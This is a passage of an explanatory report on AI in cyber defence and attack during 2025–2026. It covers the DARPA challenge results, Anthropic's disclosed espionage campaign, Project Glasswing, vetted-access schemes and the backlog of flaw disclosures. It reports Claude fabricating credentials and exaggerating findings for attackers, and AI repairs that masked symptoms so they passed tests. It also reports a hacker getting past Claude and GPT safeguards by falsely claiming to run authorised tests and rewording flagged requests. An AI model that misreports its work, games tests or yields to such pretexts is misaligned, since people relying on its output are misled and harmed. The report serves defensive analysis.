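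The systems did far better than in the semifinal a year earlier. The table's figures for the final come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), and those for the semifinal come from Andrew Carney, who managed the programme, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
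| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to a repair | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

Carney's original figures for the final were lower, at 77% found and 61% repaired, because the organisers first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the total to 63. The 68% is the share of all planted flaws that the teams repaired, although DARPA in one place describes it as the share of discovered flaws. The teams repaired about 80% of the flaws they found.

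These results combine the findings of seven systems, so a flaw counts as found even if six of them missed it. A company that used only one system would probably find fewer flaws.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, which Carney's slides define as one successful submission, such as a proof, a repair or a correct judgement of a warning. The cost per flaw was higher, because several submissions could concern the same flaw and several teams could submit the same thing. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and AI models, and by DARPA's count they found 72 different flaws, of which 54 were planted and 18 were unintentional ones already in the software. That is about $5,000 per flaw, including any repairs. Running one system would cost less, because seven teams were searching the same code, but neither figure includes the two years the teams spent building their systems.

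The 18 real flaws were perhaps the most useful result for maintainers, because the organisers could report them privately and get them fixed. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects and found that the systems had repaired 12 of them.

Their study also gives reasons to be cautious about the ranking. Team Atlanta won with 393 points to 219 for the runner-up, Trail of Bits, but much of its lead came from its system continuing to run after its closest competitors' systems had stopped. Zhang and colleagues also found 34 of the 63 planted flaws with *fuzzing*, an older method that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. They concluded that a system that applied basic methods reliably would have come in the top three. AI still helped the finalists find 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, often by working out what kind of input a program expected.

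Repairs were harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's AI tool for programmers, the 63 planted flaws and inputs that triggered them. It wrote repairs for 53 of the flaws that passed every automatic test, but two human reviewers rejected 20 of these repairs. Some faulty repairs hid the symptom and left the mistake in place, for instance by cutting off an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. One repair to an image library stopped a crash but produced the wrong colours along edges.

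The finalists' own repairs varied just as much. About 84% of Team Atlanta's repairs were correct, compared with fewer than a third for two other teams, mainly because those two teams' systems submitted bursts of bad repairs on one or two tasks. A maintainer who received repairs from either system would have had to check every one, and might have saved time by writing their own.

The finalists relied on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models are far more capable, so the shares of flaws the finalists found and repaired are a poor guide to what AI could do by the end of 2026. The difficulty of testing repairs will probably last longer, because automatic tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and a repair can pass all of them and still change how the program behaves.

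The teams agreed to publish their systems as free software, and DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million in prizes for using them in real infrastructure software. This was more open than the Forum's agreement, which benefited its members first. But the systems ran on large groups of cloud machines, with budgets of hundreds of dollars per task. Zhang and colleagues point out that individual developers and small teams need something cheap that runs on a single computer, and many of the projects that most need help depend on them.

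### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code. It investigated for ten days and closed accounts as it identified them. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the attackers got into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the company's full account.

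During the investigation, Anthropic told affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It also informed "industry partners". It has not named any of them or said when it told them, so outsiders cannot work out how long victims waited for a warning. The case appears to fit the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, since the attackers had manipulated a member's model, but Anthropic did not mention the Forum, and it is unknown whether it used that channel. The public learned of the campaign on 13 November, about two months after Anthropic first noticed it.

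Anthropic was in an unusually good position to discover the campaign because it could see the same group working against many targets at once. Each victim could see only the attack on its own network, and might not have known that AI was involved. But Anthropic could not see what the group did with other companies' models.

The most disputed claim was Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as going ahead with a break-in or stealing particular data. In its shorter public account, Anthropic said people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each hacking campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

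Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) and Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* both reported doubts about Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic didn't explain clearly what it had measured. Its full report applies the estimate to "tactical" work, which leaves out choosing targets and planning, while its shorter account applies it to the whole campaign. If Anthropic was counting separate actions, a trivial step by the model would count as much as a person's decision about whom to attack.

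According to Anthropic, Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its results, which reduced the benefit of letting it work alone. Many of Claude's actions may therefore have achieved nothing, and AI's share of the useful work could be much lower than its share of the actions.

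Anthropic first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, and a day later corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. The corrected speed is still too fast for a person typing, which supports the claim that software did most of the work. But criminals and spies have long used automated tools that fast, and speed alone doesn't show how much of the attack the model directed without human input.

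Security researchers complained that Anthropic published no *indicators of compromise*, technical traces such as the internet addresses an attacker used. Reports on a break-in usually include them so that other organisations can search their own records for the same traces. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an article on the University of Melbourne's website, listed these indicators first among the missing details. One security consultant dismissed the report as "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

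Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the US senator Chris Murphy that he was being manipulated by people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning that established AI companies were using fear to get rules that would suit them. Anthropic benefits when people see it as the company that catches dangerous attackers, and Meta competes with Anthropic, but these interests don't establish what happened. Anthropic also admitted that Claude had produced false results and that only a small number of break-ins had succeeded, which made the attack look less impressive.

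The basic story is probably true, because Anthropic had access to the attackers' accounts and had little to gain from inventing a case in which its own product helped foreign spies. The 80% to 90% figure is much less certain, since only Anthropic has the records it is based on.

Anthropic may have left out the technical traces for reasons such as protecting victims or an ongoing investigation. It also reported that the attackers relied mostly on common, freely available tools, which leave fewer distinctive traces than custom ones. The attackers' internet addresses might still have been useful. Anthropic may have given them privately to the organisations it contacted, which could then have searched their own networks for the group. Other companies in the same industries had only the public report, which contained no technical traces to search for.

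## April to June 2026: Developers give selected firms first access to flaw-finding models

In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers had to check Claude's work because it exaggerated and sometimes made things up. On 7 April 2026, less than five months after reporting that campaign, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which needed much less supervision. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

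A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to play video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without exposing the mistake. The model also combined several flaws in Linux into an exploit that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

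Anthropic decided not to put Mythos Preview on general sale. Attackers could also use the model to find flaws, and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that reliably blocked harmful requests. Such safeguards are hard to build because a company testing its own email server and a criminal planning to break into it may ask the model for the same thing. Anthropic also expected other developers to have similar models soon, perhaps without safeguards. It therefore set up Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview first to organisations whose software many others depend on, so that they could fix flaws in that software before attackers had a model as good.

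### The partners, and the part of cloud and chip companies

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch. Three run large cloud services (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft) and two design chips (Nvidia and Broadcom). CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco sell security products, and Cisco also makes network equipment. The others were Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

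Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security, including $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j. Partners agreed to share with each other what they learned, as far as they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days.

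The cloud companies could use Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own services early. They also sold the other partners access to it through their clouds, which probably brought in some income. Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic, and Microsoft later released its own security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, as the newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reported. By November, Amazon's cloud also carried OpenAI's security models.

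A developer that sells its model through another company's cloud may know less about who is using it and why. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit access through other companies' platforms for this reason. In June Anthropic began requiring that records of all use of its Mythos-class models, including use through other companies' clouds, be kept for 30 days so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests.

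The chip companies' contribution is harder to assess, because Anthropic published no results from Nvidia or Broadcom. Both companies could use the model to check the low-level software that runs on their chips. Glasswing also brought chip makers, operating system makers and cloud providers together before the next flaw like Spectre or Meltdown appeared. Anthropic later acknowledged that its first group had too few hardware companies.

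### What the partners found

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's first update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Most had found hundreds each, and several told Anthropic they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers did. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model at the launch. Palo Alto Networks put out a release with over five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster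 than before. At one bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email.

Mozilla's result is the most useful of these because it is a count of repairs, which outsiders can inspect in Firefox's public code. The comparison with the older model is rough because Mozilla may have searched longer or in more places the second time, and nobody has separated that effect from the effect of a better model.

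The total of 10,000 is harder to interpret because Anthropic did not say who judged the severity. In its separate search of open-source projects, reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and found that 1,587 were real but only 1,094 deserved the rating. If the partners' total relies on the model's own ratings, the true figure could be nearer 6,000, still a large number for 50 organisations to find in weeks.

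On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware among the industries it wanted to reach. For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Hale (2026) reported in *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* that the telecoms company BT was the first British firm to join publicly.

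A week later Anthropic released the next version under two names. Partners received Claude Mythos 5, and the public received Claude Fable 5, the same model with added safeguards. Separate AI systems called *classifiers* check each request to Fable 5, and if one concerns hacking, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic said the classifiers would also catch some harmless requests. It suspended both models after a US export control directive and later restored them.

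### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI relied more on checking users than on restricting the model. It had started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, and on 14 April, a week after Glasswing's launch, it announced that it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's more restrictive approach.

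OpenAI gave the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model trained further for security work. The general model refuses many requests that could help an attacker, but GPT-5.4-Cyber refuses fewer. It can also examine a finished program for flaws or malicious behaviour without the source code, which a hospital that suspects a supplier's software, for example, often doesn't have.

By late November OpenAI had renamed the programme Daybreak and divided it into two tiers. The table compares both tiers with ordinary access, using the rules OpenAI gives its customers.

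| | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Adults, companies and governments | Companies only |
| Intended work | Writing and reviewing secure code | Triage, studying malicious software, responding to break-ins | Authorised break-in tests and research on flaws |
| Models that refuse less | None | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models | Also the newest general models and GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

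Individuals need a paid account, must prove their identity and must sign in with a physical security key, a small device that a thief can't copy over the internet. Companies go through a separate review, in which OpenAI may ask about their security work and how they plan to use the model. Approved users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and may not pass their access to customers. OpenAI still blocks requests that look abusive.

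These checks make it harder to borrow or steal an account, but they are better at confirming someone's identity than their intentions. They can also fail, as when OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process and had to remove access from the affected individuals, who then had to reapply.

By autumn the two companies' schemes looked more alike. OpenAI reserved its strongest security models for approved organisations. On 6 October Anthropic opened an expanded three-tier programme that security teams could apply to join, and it moved the Glasswing partners into one of the tiers.

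### How long the head start lasted

Restricting a model helps defenders only if they repair their software before attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere. How long they have depends largely on how soon equally good *open-weight models* appear. Developers of these models publish the files needed to run them, so anyone can download one and use it privately. The developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it, and users can often remove its safeguards.

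The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the gap between open-weight and closed models as time for defenders to prepare. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it matched each open-weight model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well. The table also includes a later estimate from *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI.

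| Test | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, earlier tests | Several, January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Some security companies thought the gap was smaller. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Graphistry and Semgrep each found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as leading American models at investigating attacks or finding flaws. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The choice of tasks probably explains part of the disagreement, since AISI also found a smaller gap on short tasks than on long attacks.

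If Epoch AI's estimate applies to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched it in October or early November 2026. The first partners would have had six or seven months to prepare, and those that joined in June would have had at most five. But the estimated gap is an average over many models, and AISI warned that its measurements could not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would make a jump as large as the one in April.

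In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was still well behind the leading American models. For their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American testing centres had it attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI, the British centre, estimates that the attack would take an expert about 20 hours. TechInformed reported that the leading American models got through an average of 28.5 steps, while Kimi K3 managed 17 and GLM-5.2 only 11. The centres concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in.

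By the end of October, however, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet shipped them to users. Starting from a fix is easier than finding a new flaw, so this does not prove that GLM-5.3 equalled Mythos Preview. But it means attackers could by then do some of the work that had worried Anthropic in April, using a model that nobody could take away from them.

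Closed models also shortened the head start. AISI counted both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also tested in April, among the largest jumps it had seen. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available with safeguards, so an attacker who could get past them would have had to wait much less than six months.

Safeguards on slightly older models had been easy to get past. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker with little apparent skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models he was carrying out authorised tests. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and carried on. Uren argues that keeping dangerous models from attackers is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on improving defences.

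The case weakens the argument for restricted access less than Uren suggests. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit flaws that experts had missed for years, while this hacker mostly needed help with ordinary break-ins. Newer safeguards are also stronger. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the safeguards on Fable 5, and in over 1,000 hours none found a method that worked on every kind of request, though AISI made some progress towards one in a short test. But Uren is right that the restrictions gave little protection to a company with badly maintained systems, because attackers could already break into it with generally available models.

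Defenders' gains also depended on who had to make the repairs. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws within weeks because it has paid staff who know the code. Volunteer projects moved much more slowly. Almost seven months after the launch, Anthropic knew of fixes for only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported to open-source maintainers. The head start probably helped large software companies a good deal, and much more than it helped everyone who relies on the unrepaired projects.

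### Moonshot removes attack material from training

A company that publishes its model's weights can't vet users, so Moonshot tried to limit the model's hacking ability instead. On 23 October 2026 it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by 4 November. It had removed hacking material from the model's training text and from the practice tasks it used later in training, while keeping the model's general programming skills. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

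Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts and compared the two on its own test of finding and exploiting real flaws. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
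| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3, presumably because a model that is good at writing and understanding programs can work out much of the rest. An attacker who wanted the missing skill could also have used DeepSeek's model, which scored higher.

The method still has the advantage of being harder to reverse than training a model to refuse. AISI notes that users who have the weights can often undo refusal training easily, whereas here they would have to supply the missing material and train the model on it. Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention, but a model that is worse at finding flaws is also less useful to these defenders.

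### Objections to selective access

The security expert Bruce Schneier dismissed Glasswing as a publicity success. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic asked people to trust its figures without releasing the details. He also found it strange that maintainers had patched so few of the flaws.

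His denial is too strong if it covers April, when AISI's tests showed Mythos Preview making a jump that only GPT-5.5 shared, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. By June, when he wrote, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was much less clear. Anthropic also acknowledged that many models on general sale could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

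His complaint about secrecy is stronger. Anthropic said that publishing details of the flaws before users had installed the patches would put those users at risk, which is the usual reason for coordinated disclosure. That justifies withholding the details, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic gave no count of flaws and repairs for each partner or didn't say who had rated the flaws.

Smaller organisations complained that Glasswing left them out, much as the secrecy over Spectre and Meltdown had left out smaller cloud companies. Anthropic says that repairing widely used software protects everyone who uses it. A small bank that runs Windows, for example, benefits from Microsoft's repairs without having the model. But the bank still has to install them, and it gets no such help with software it wrote itself or bought from a minor supplier. Anthropic offered large customers a tool that uses its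 publicly available models, and they patched more than 2,100 flaws with it in three weeks. In June, when Glasswing had about 200 members, Anthropic conceded that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

US officials had pressed for more federal agencies to get access to Mythos, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

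Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the arrangement. It won publicity as the developer of a model too dangerous to sell, and the free credits introduced large companies to a product they would later pay for. But it gave up two months of general sales, and Mozilla's repairs are useful whatever Anthropic's motives were. The more lasting problem is that a company with products to sell was choosing which other companies got protection first. Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body with members from government and industry might eventually take over such work.

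In May 2026 ten US trade groups sent a letter asking the government to do more to coordinate the response to AI cyber risks. The groups, which included the Independent Community Bankers of America, the Healthcare Leadership Council and the National Electrical Manufacturers Association, represented many organisations outside Glasswing. They argued that industries now depend on each other too much to manage these risks separately (Salivio, 2026, *US trade groups call for AI cyber risk coordination*). They wanted regular joint work between AI developers, infrastructure operators and federal agencies, a CVE system that could handle more flaws, and simpler rules for reporting incidents. But they asked AI companies only for voluntary practices, which would have left Anthropic and OpenAI free to decide who got their models first.

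## May to November 2026: Reports of flaws outrun repairs

Mozilla and other companies with early access to Mythos Preview could search their own code and repair the flaws they found. Most open-source maintainers instead received reports of flaws that others had found, and many soon had more reports than they could handle. On 22 May 2026, Anthropic opened a disclosure dashboard, where it publishes figures on the reports it sends. The figures cover only flaws that Claude models found in open-source software. They exclude flaws that the Glasswing partners found in their own products and flaws that other companies and researchers reported.

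### From candidate to repair

The table compares the figures that Anthropic published in May with those for 2 November.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after this review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without this review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
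| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The candidate count includes every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone checked it, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). It therefore mostly measures how much searching Anthropic has done. The May figure covered only Mythos Preview, while the November figure also includes other Claude models. At least 28,000 of the November candidates had gone to neither an outside firm nor a maintainer.

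The 94.2% applies only to the candidates that the firms reviewed. Anthropic prioritizes those that seem most serious, so the rate for the rest could be quite different. The firms also count a flaw as real even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because normal use of the program never reaches the faulty code. A report of a "confirmed" flaw may therefore be useless to the maintainer.

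Maintainers had not received reviewed reports of about 4,100 confirmed flaws. Some of these flaws were probably duplicates that didn't need a report, but many were waiting for someone to write one.

Most reports skipped the outside review. According to the dashboard in May, Anthropic sent these reports at the maintainers' request. By November the chart no longer included that explanation, and Anthropic gave such requests as only one of its reasons for sending them. If these reports had the same 5.8% false-alarm rate as the reviewed candidates, maintainers would have received about 190 false alarms. The true number could be much higher, because nobody outside Anthropic had checked these reports first.

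A flaw counts as acknowledged once the maintainer replies, whatever the reply. The share of reports with a reply fell from 91% in May to 71% in November, as the number of projects rose from 281 to 680. A flaw counts as patched when a fix appears after Anthropic has sent its report. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic has to use Claude to search for those fixes, so it probably misses some of them.

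### How the backlog grew

In the 164 days between the two sets of figures, the number of reported flaws rose by 3,491, or about 21 a day, while the number of known patches rose by 532, or about 3 a day. The number of reported flaws without a known patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate of repair, maintainers would need almost four years to patch them all, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

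The calculation is rough. Before the November update, Anthropic found that many of its reports duplicated others and stopped counting the duplicates, so it sent more than 21 reports a day. Not all 4,458 reports need a repair, because some are false alarms and others describe flaws that maintainers have decided not to fix.

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: many reports were still within the 90 days its policy allowed for a fix, its count missed some patches, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason no longer explains much, because the 90 days had passed by late August for all 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still have had no known patch.

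Anthropic also said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the flaws that maintainers had patched. Maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 flaws that Anthropic estimated were high or critical in severity, compared with 6% of all reported flaws, so they seem to have worked on the serious ones first.

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled between May and November, to 12%. But to stop the backlog from growing, maintainers would have had to work more than six times as fast, or Anthropic would have had to send far fewer reports. Holding reports back would make the figures look better but leave flaws in place that maintainers didn't know about.

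### Checking the figures from outside

Anthropic keeps unrepaired flaws secret, so outsiders would normally have to trust its figures. It tries to reduce this problem by publishing a ledger of *hashes*. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula produces from a document. The same document always gives the same hash, but nobody can in practice work out the document from its hash or write a different document with the same hash.

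Anthropic writes a record of each flaw that it has reported or plans to report. The record includes the faulty code's location, the steps to reproduce the flaw, and severity ratings from Claude and the outside firm. Anthropic publishes only the record's hash at first, and normally publishes the record when the period of secrecy ends. Anyone can then download the record, calculate its hash and compare it with the one in the ledger. If the hashes match, Anthropic has not changed the record since it made the original hash.

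This prevents Anthropic from adding impressive details later or quietly changing a severity rating. It also makes failures harder to hide, because Anthropic promises never to remove a hash and marks the findings it abandons as withdrawn. The November ledger had 7,349 entries, many more than the number of reports, partly because it includes withdrawn findings and flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported.

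A matching hash doesn't show that the flaw is real, that the maintainer received a report, or when Anthropic found the flaw. The ledger's dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash was first made public. To check a date independently, someone would need an old copy of the ledger page.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on flaws, has compared the ledger with Anthropic's other claims. In June Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, found ten flaws that had passed the 90-day deadline without Anthropic revealing them. The ledger also lacked a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicised in April. (The November dashboard includes it.)

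Anthropic didn't update the ledger until late August. Writing about that update in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) pointed out that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws but the ledger only 202. Some of the difference may come from flaws that maintainers had patched but Anthropic was still keeping secret. Garrity suspected that Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger and had not reviewed it carefully enough.

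Two of Garrity's other criticisms are weaker. He calculated that maintainers had fixed only 0.8% of Anthropic's findings, but he divided the fixes by all 26,153 candidates, most of which maintainers didn't know about. He also doubted the high rate of confirmed flaws because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. But Anthropic withdraws entries for several reasons, including when it edits a record and has to publish a new hash, so a withdrawal doesn't necessarily mean the finding was false.

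His point about severity is more serious. Of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic answers that maintainers often apply rules specific to their project, which Claude doesn't have when it rates a flaw.

Anthropic's own comparison looks much better, with Claude and the outside firms giving the same rating to 88% of 1,868 flaws. But it covers only flaws in the ledger, which probably omits many that the firms downgraded, because Anthropic reports the most serious confirmed flaws first. Even among the flaws in the ledger, the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings. Maintainers might have some reason to play down flaws in their own software, but they also know best how people use it. A maintainer who relied on Claude's ratings to decide what to fix first would probably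 treat too many flaws as urgent.

Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Other people had presumably found the same flaws while Anthropic's findings waited for review, and he expects this to happen more often as the remaining candidates get older.

### What maintainers receive

Maintainers were already receiving large numbers of worthless reports before Anthropic's arrived. A person who knows little about security can ask a chatbot to find a flaw in a well-known program and send in the answer, which may describe, in convincing technical language, a flaw that doesn't exist. The maintainer may need hours to be sure that a report produced in a few minutes is wrong.

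Projects that paid for reports gave people an extra reason to submit them. The maintainers of curl, a free tool that many programs use to transfer data, ended their public reward scheme after unverified AI-written reports overwhelmed them, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body. The maintainers of FFmpeg called such reports "CVE slop". The Alliance warned that good reports may be delayed by bad ones, so AI could make open-source software less secure.

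Reports from the best models are much better, but maintainers still have to check them. Garrity cites Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, who had to examine five findings from Mythos to identify one security flaw. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Five findings from a single project are too few to compare with the outside firms' 94%, and experts had already searched curl's code thoroughly.

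By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of time, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly so they could design patches. Anthropic's policy is now to try to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports.

Since November 2020, one person had tracked all security reports for GNOME, which makes a widely used Linux desktop, on a wiki page he updated by hand. In July he wrote on GNOME's developer blog that reports of flaws found without AI had become "moderately unusual", though he gave no count (GNOME, 2026). Some GNOME projects ban AI-written content, and he said he would stop forwarding reports to them because nearly all would break their rules. He would only tell the maintainers that a report existed.

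He described the job as mostly secretarial and not a huge amount of work, but he was tired of it. He planned to stop taking new reports on 1 November, and nobody had yet agreed to replace him. A project like GNOME can lose its whole system for tracking reports when one person gives up the job.

### Shorter deadlines

GNOME also cut the time before it publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30, for reports received from 1 August. Its maintainers usually fixed a flaw within three weeks or didn't fix it at all, so the remaining weeks of secrecy achieved little. Publication sometimes helped, because people who didn't normally work on the project might try to repair a flaw once it had a CVE record.

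The Linux kernel's developers went further and, according to GNOME's post, immediately publish reports that seem to come from AI, on the assumption that attackers can find the same flaws with the same tools. GNOME thought this was extreme and unkind to maintainers, who might feel pressure to produce a fix at once. On the oss-security mailing list, the developer Sebastian Pipping (2026) objected even to 30 days and hoped other projects would not copy it.

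Anthropic is shortening its deadlines too. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives maintainers 30 days to fix a high or critical flaw and 45 days for any other, starting with reports sent on or after 1 January 2027. The limit for flaws that attackers are already using is seven days. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days, or seven if attackers are using the flaw. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing the full technical details, down from 45.

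Other AI developers have different disclosure policies. In July 2025 Google's Project Zero, which has a 90-day disclosure deadline, began naming the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw. This warns companies that use the product to expect a patch. OpenAI's June 2025 policy set no fixed deadline by default, which gives maintainers more time but also lets a slow company delay longer.

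A short deadline makes sense for a flaw that another model could easily find, because secrecy gives users little protection. It makes less sense for a complicated flaw, or for a volunteer who receives twenty reports in the same week. Anthropic's new deadlines will also be hard to apply at its current pace. If Anthropic keeps to them, it may have to publish thousands of unrepaired flaws, but if it makes exceptions for most flaws, maintainers will learn not to take the deadlines seriously.

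Governments have concentrated on helping companies to receive reports of flaws. On 15 July CISA, the NSA, the British and Dutch national cyber security centres and Japan's JPCERT/CC, which coordinates the country's response to attacks, issued joint guidance on disclosure. It is for software makers and online services that want to set up a disclosure programme and work with outside researchers. The guidance encourages them to be open about how they receive, assess and repair reported flaws, according to Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog. This should help companies that have no procedure for outsiders' reports, but volunteer projects that already have one mainly need people to do the work.

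### Industry groups that pool reports

Several companies may scan the same popular library and each report what they find. Four industry efforts, all announced between May and July 2026, try to reduce this duplication, help with repairs or provide better tools. Some work under an *embargo*, an agreed period in which only selected organisations know about a flaw.

| Effort | Who pays | Who checks reports | Who writes fixes |
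|---|---|---|---|
| Akrites (Linux Foundation) | Member companies, with seed money from the Alpha-Omega fund | A shared response team | The response team and members' engineers, with maintainers where possible |
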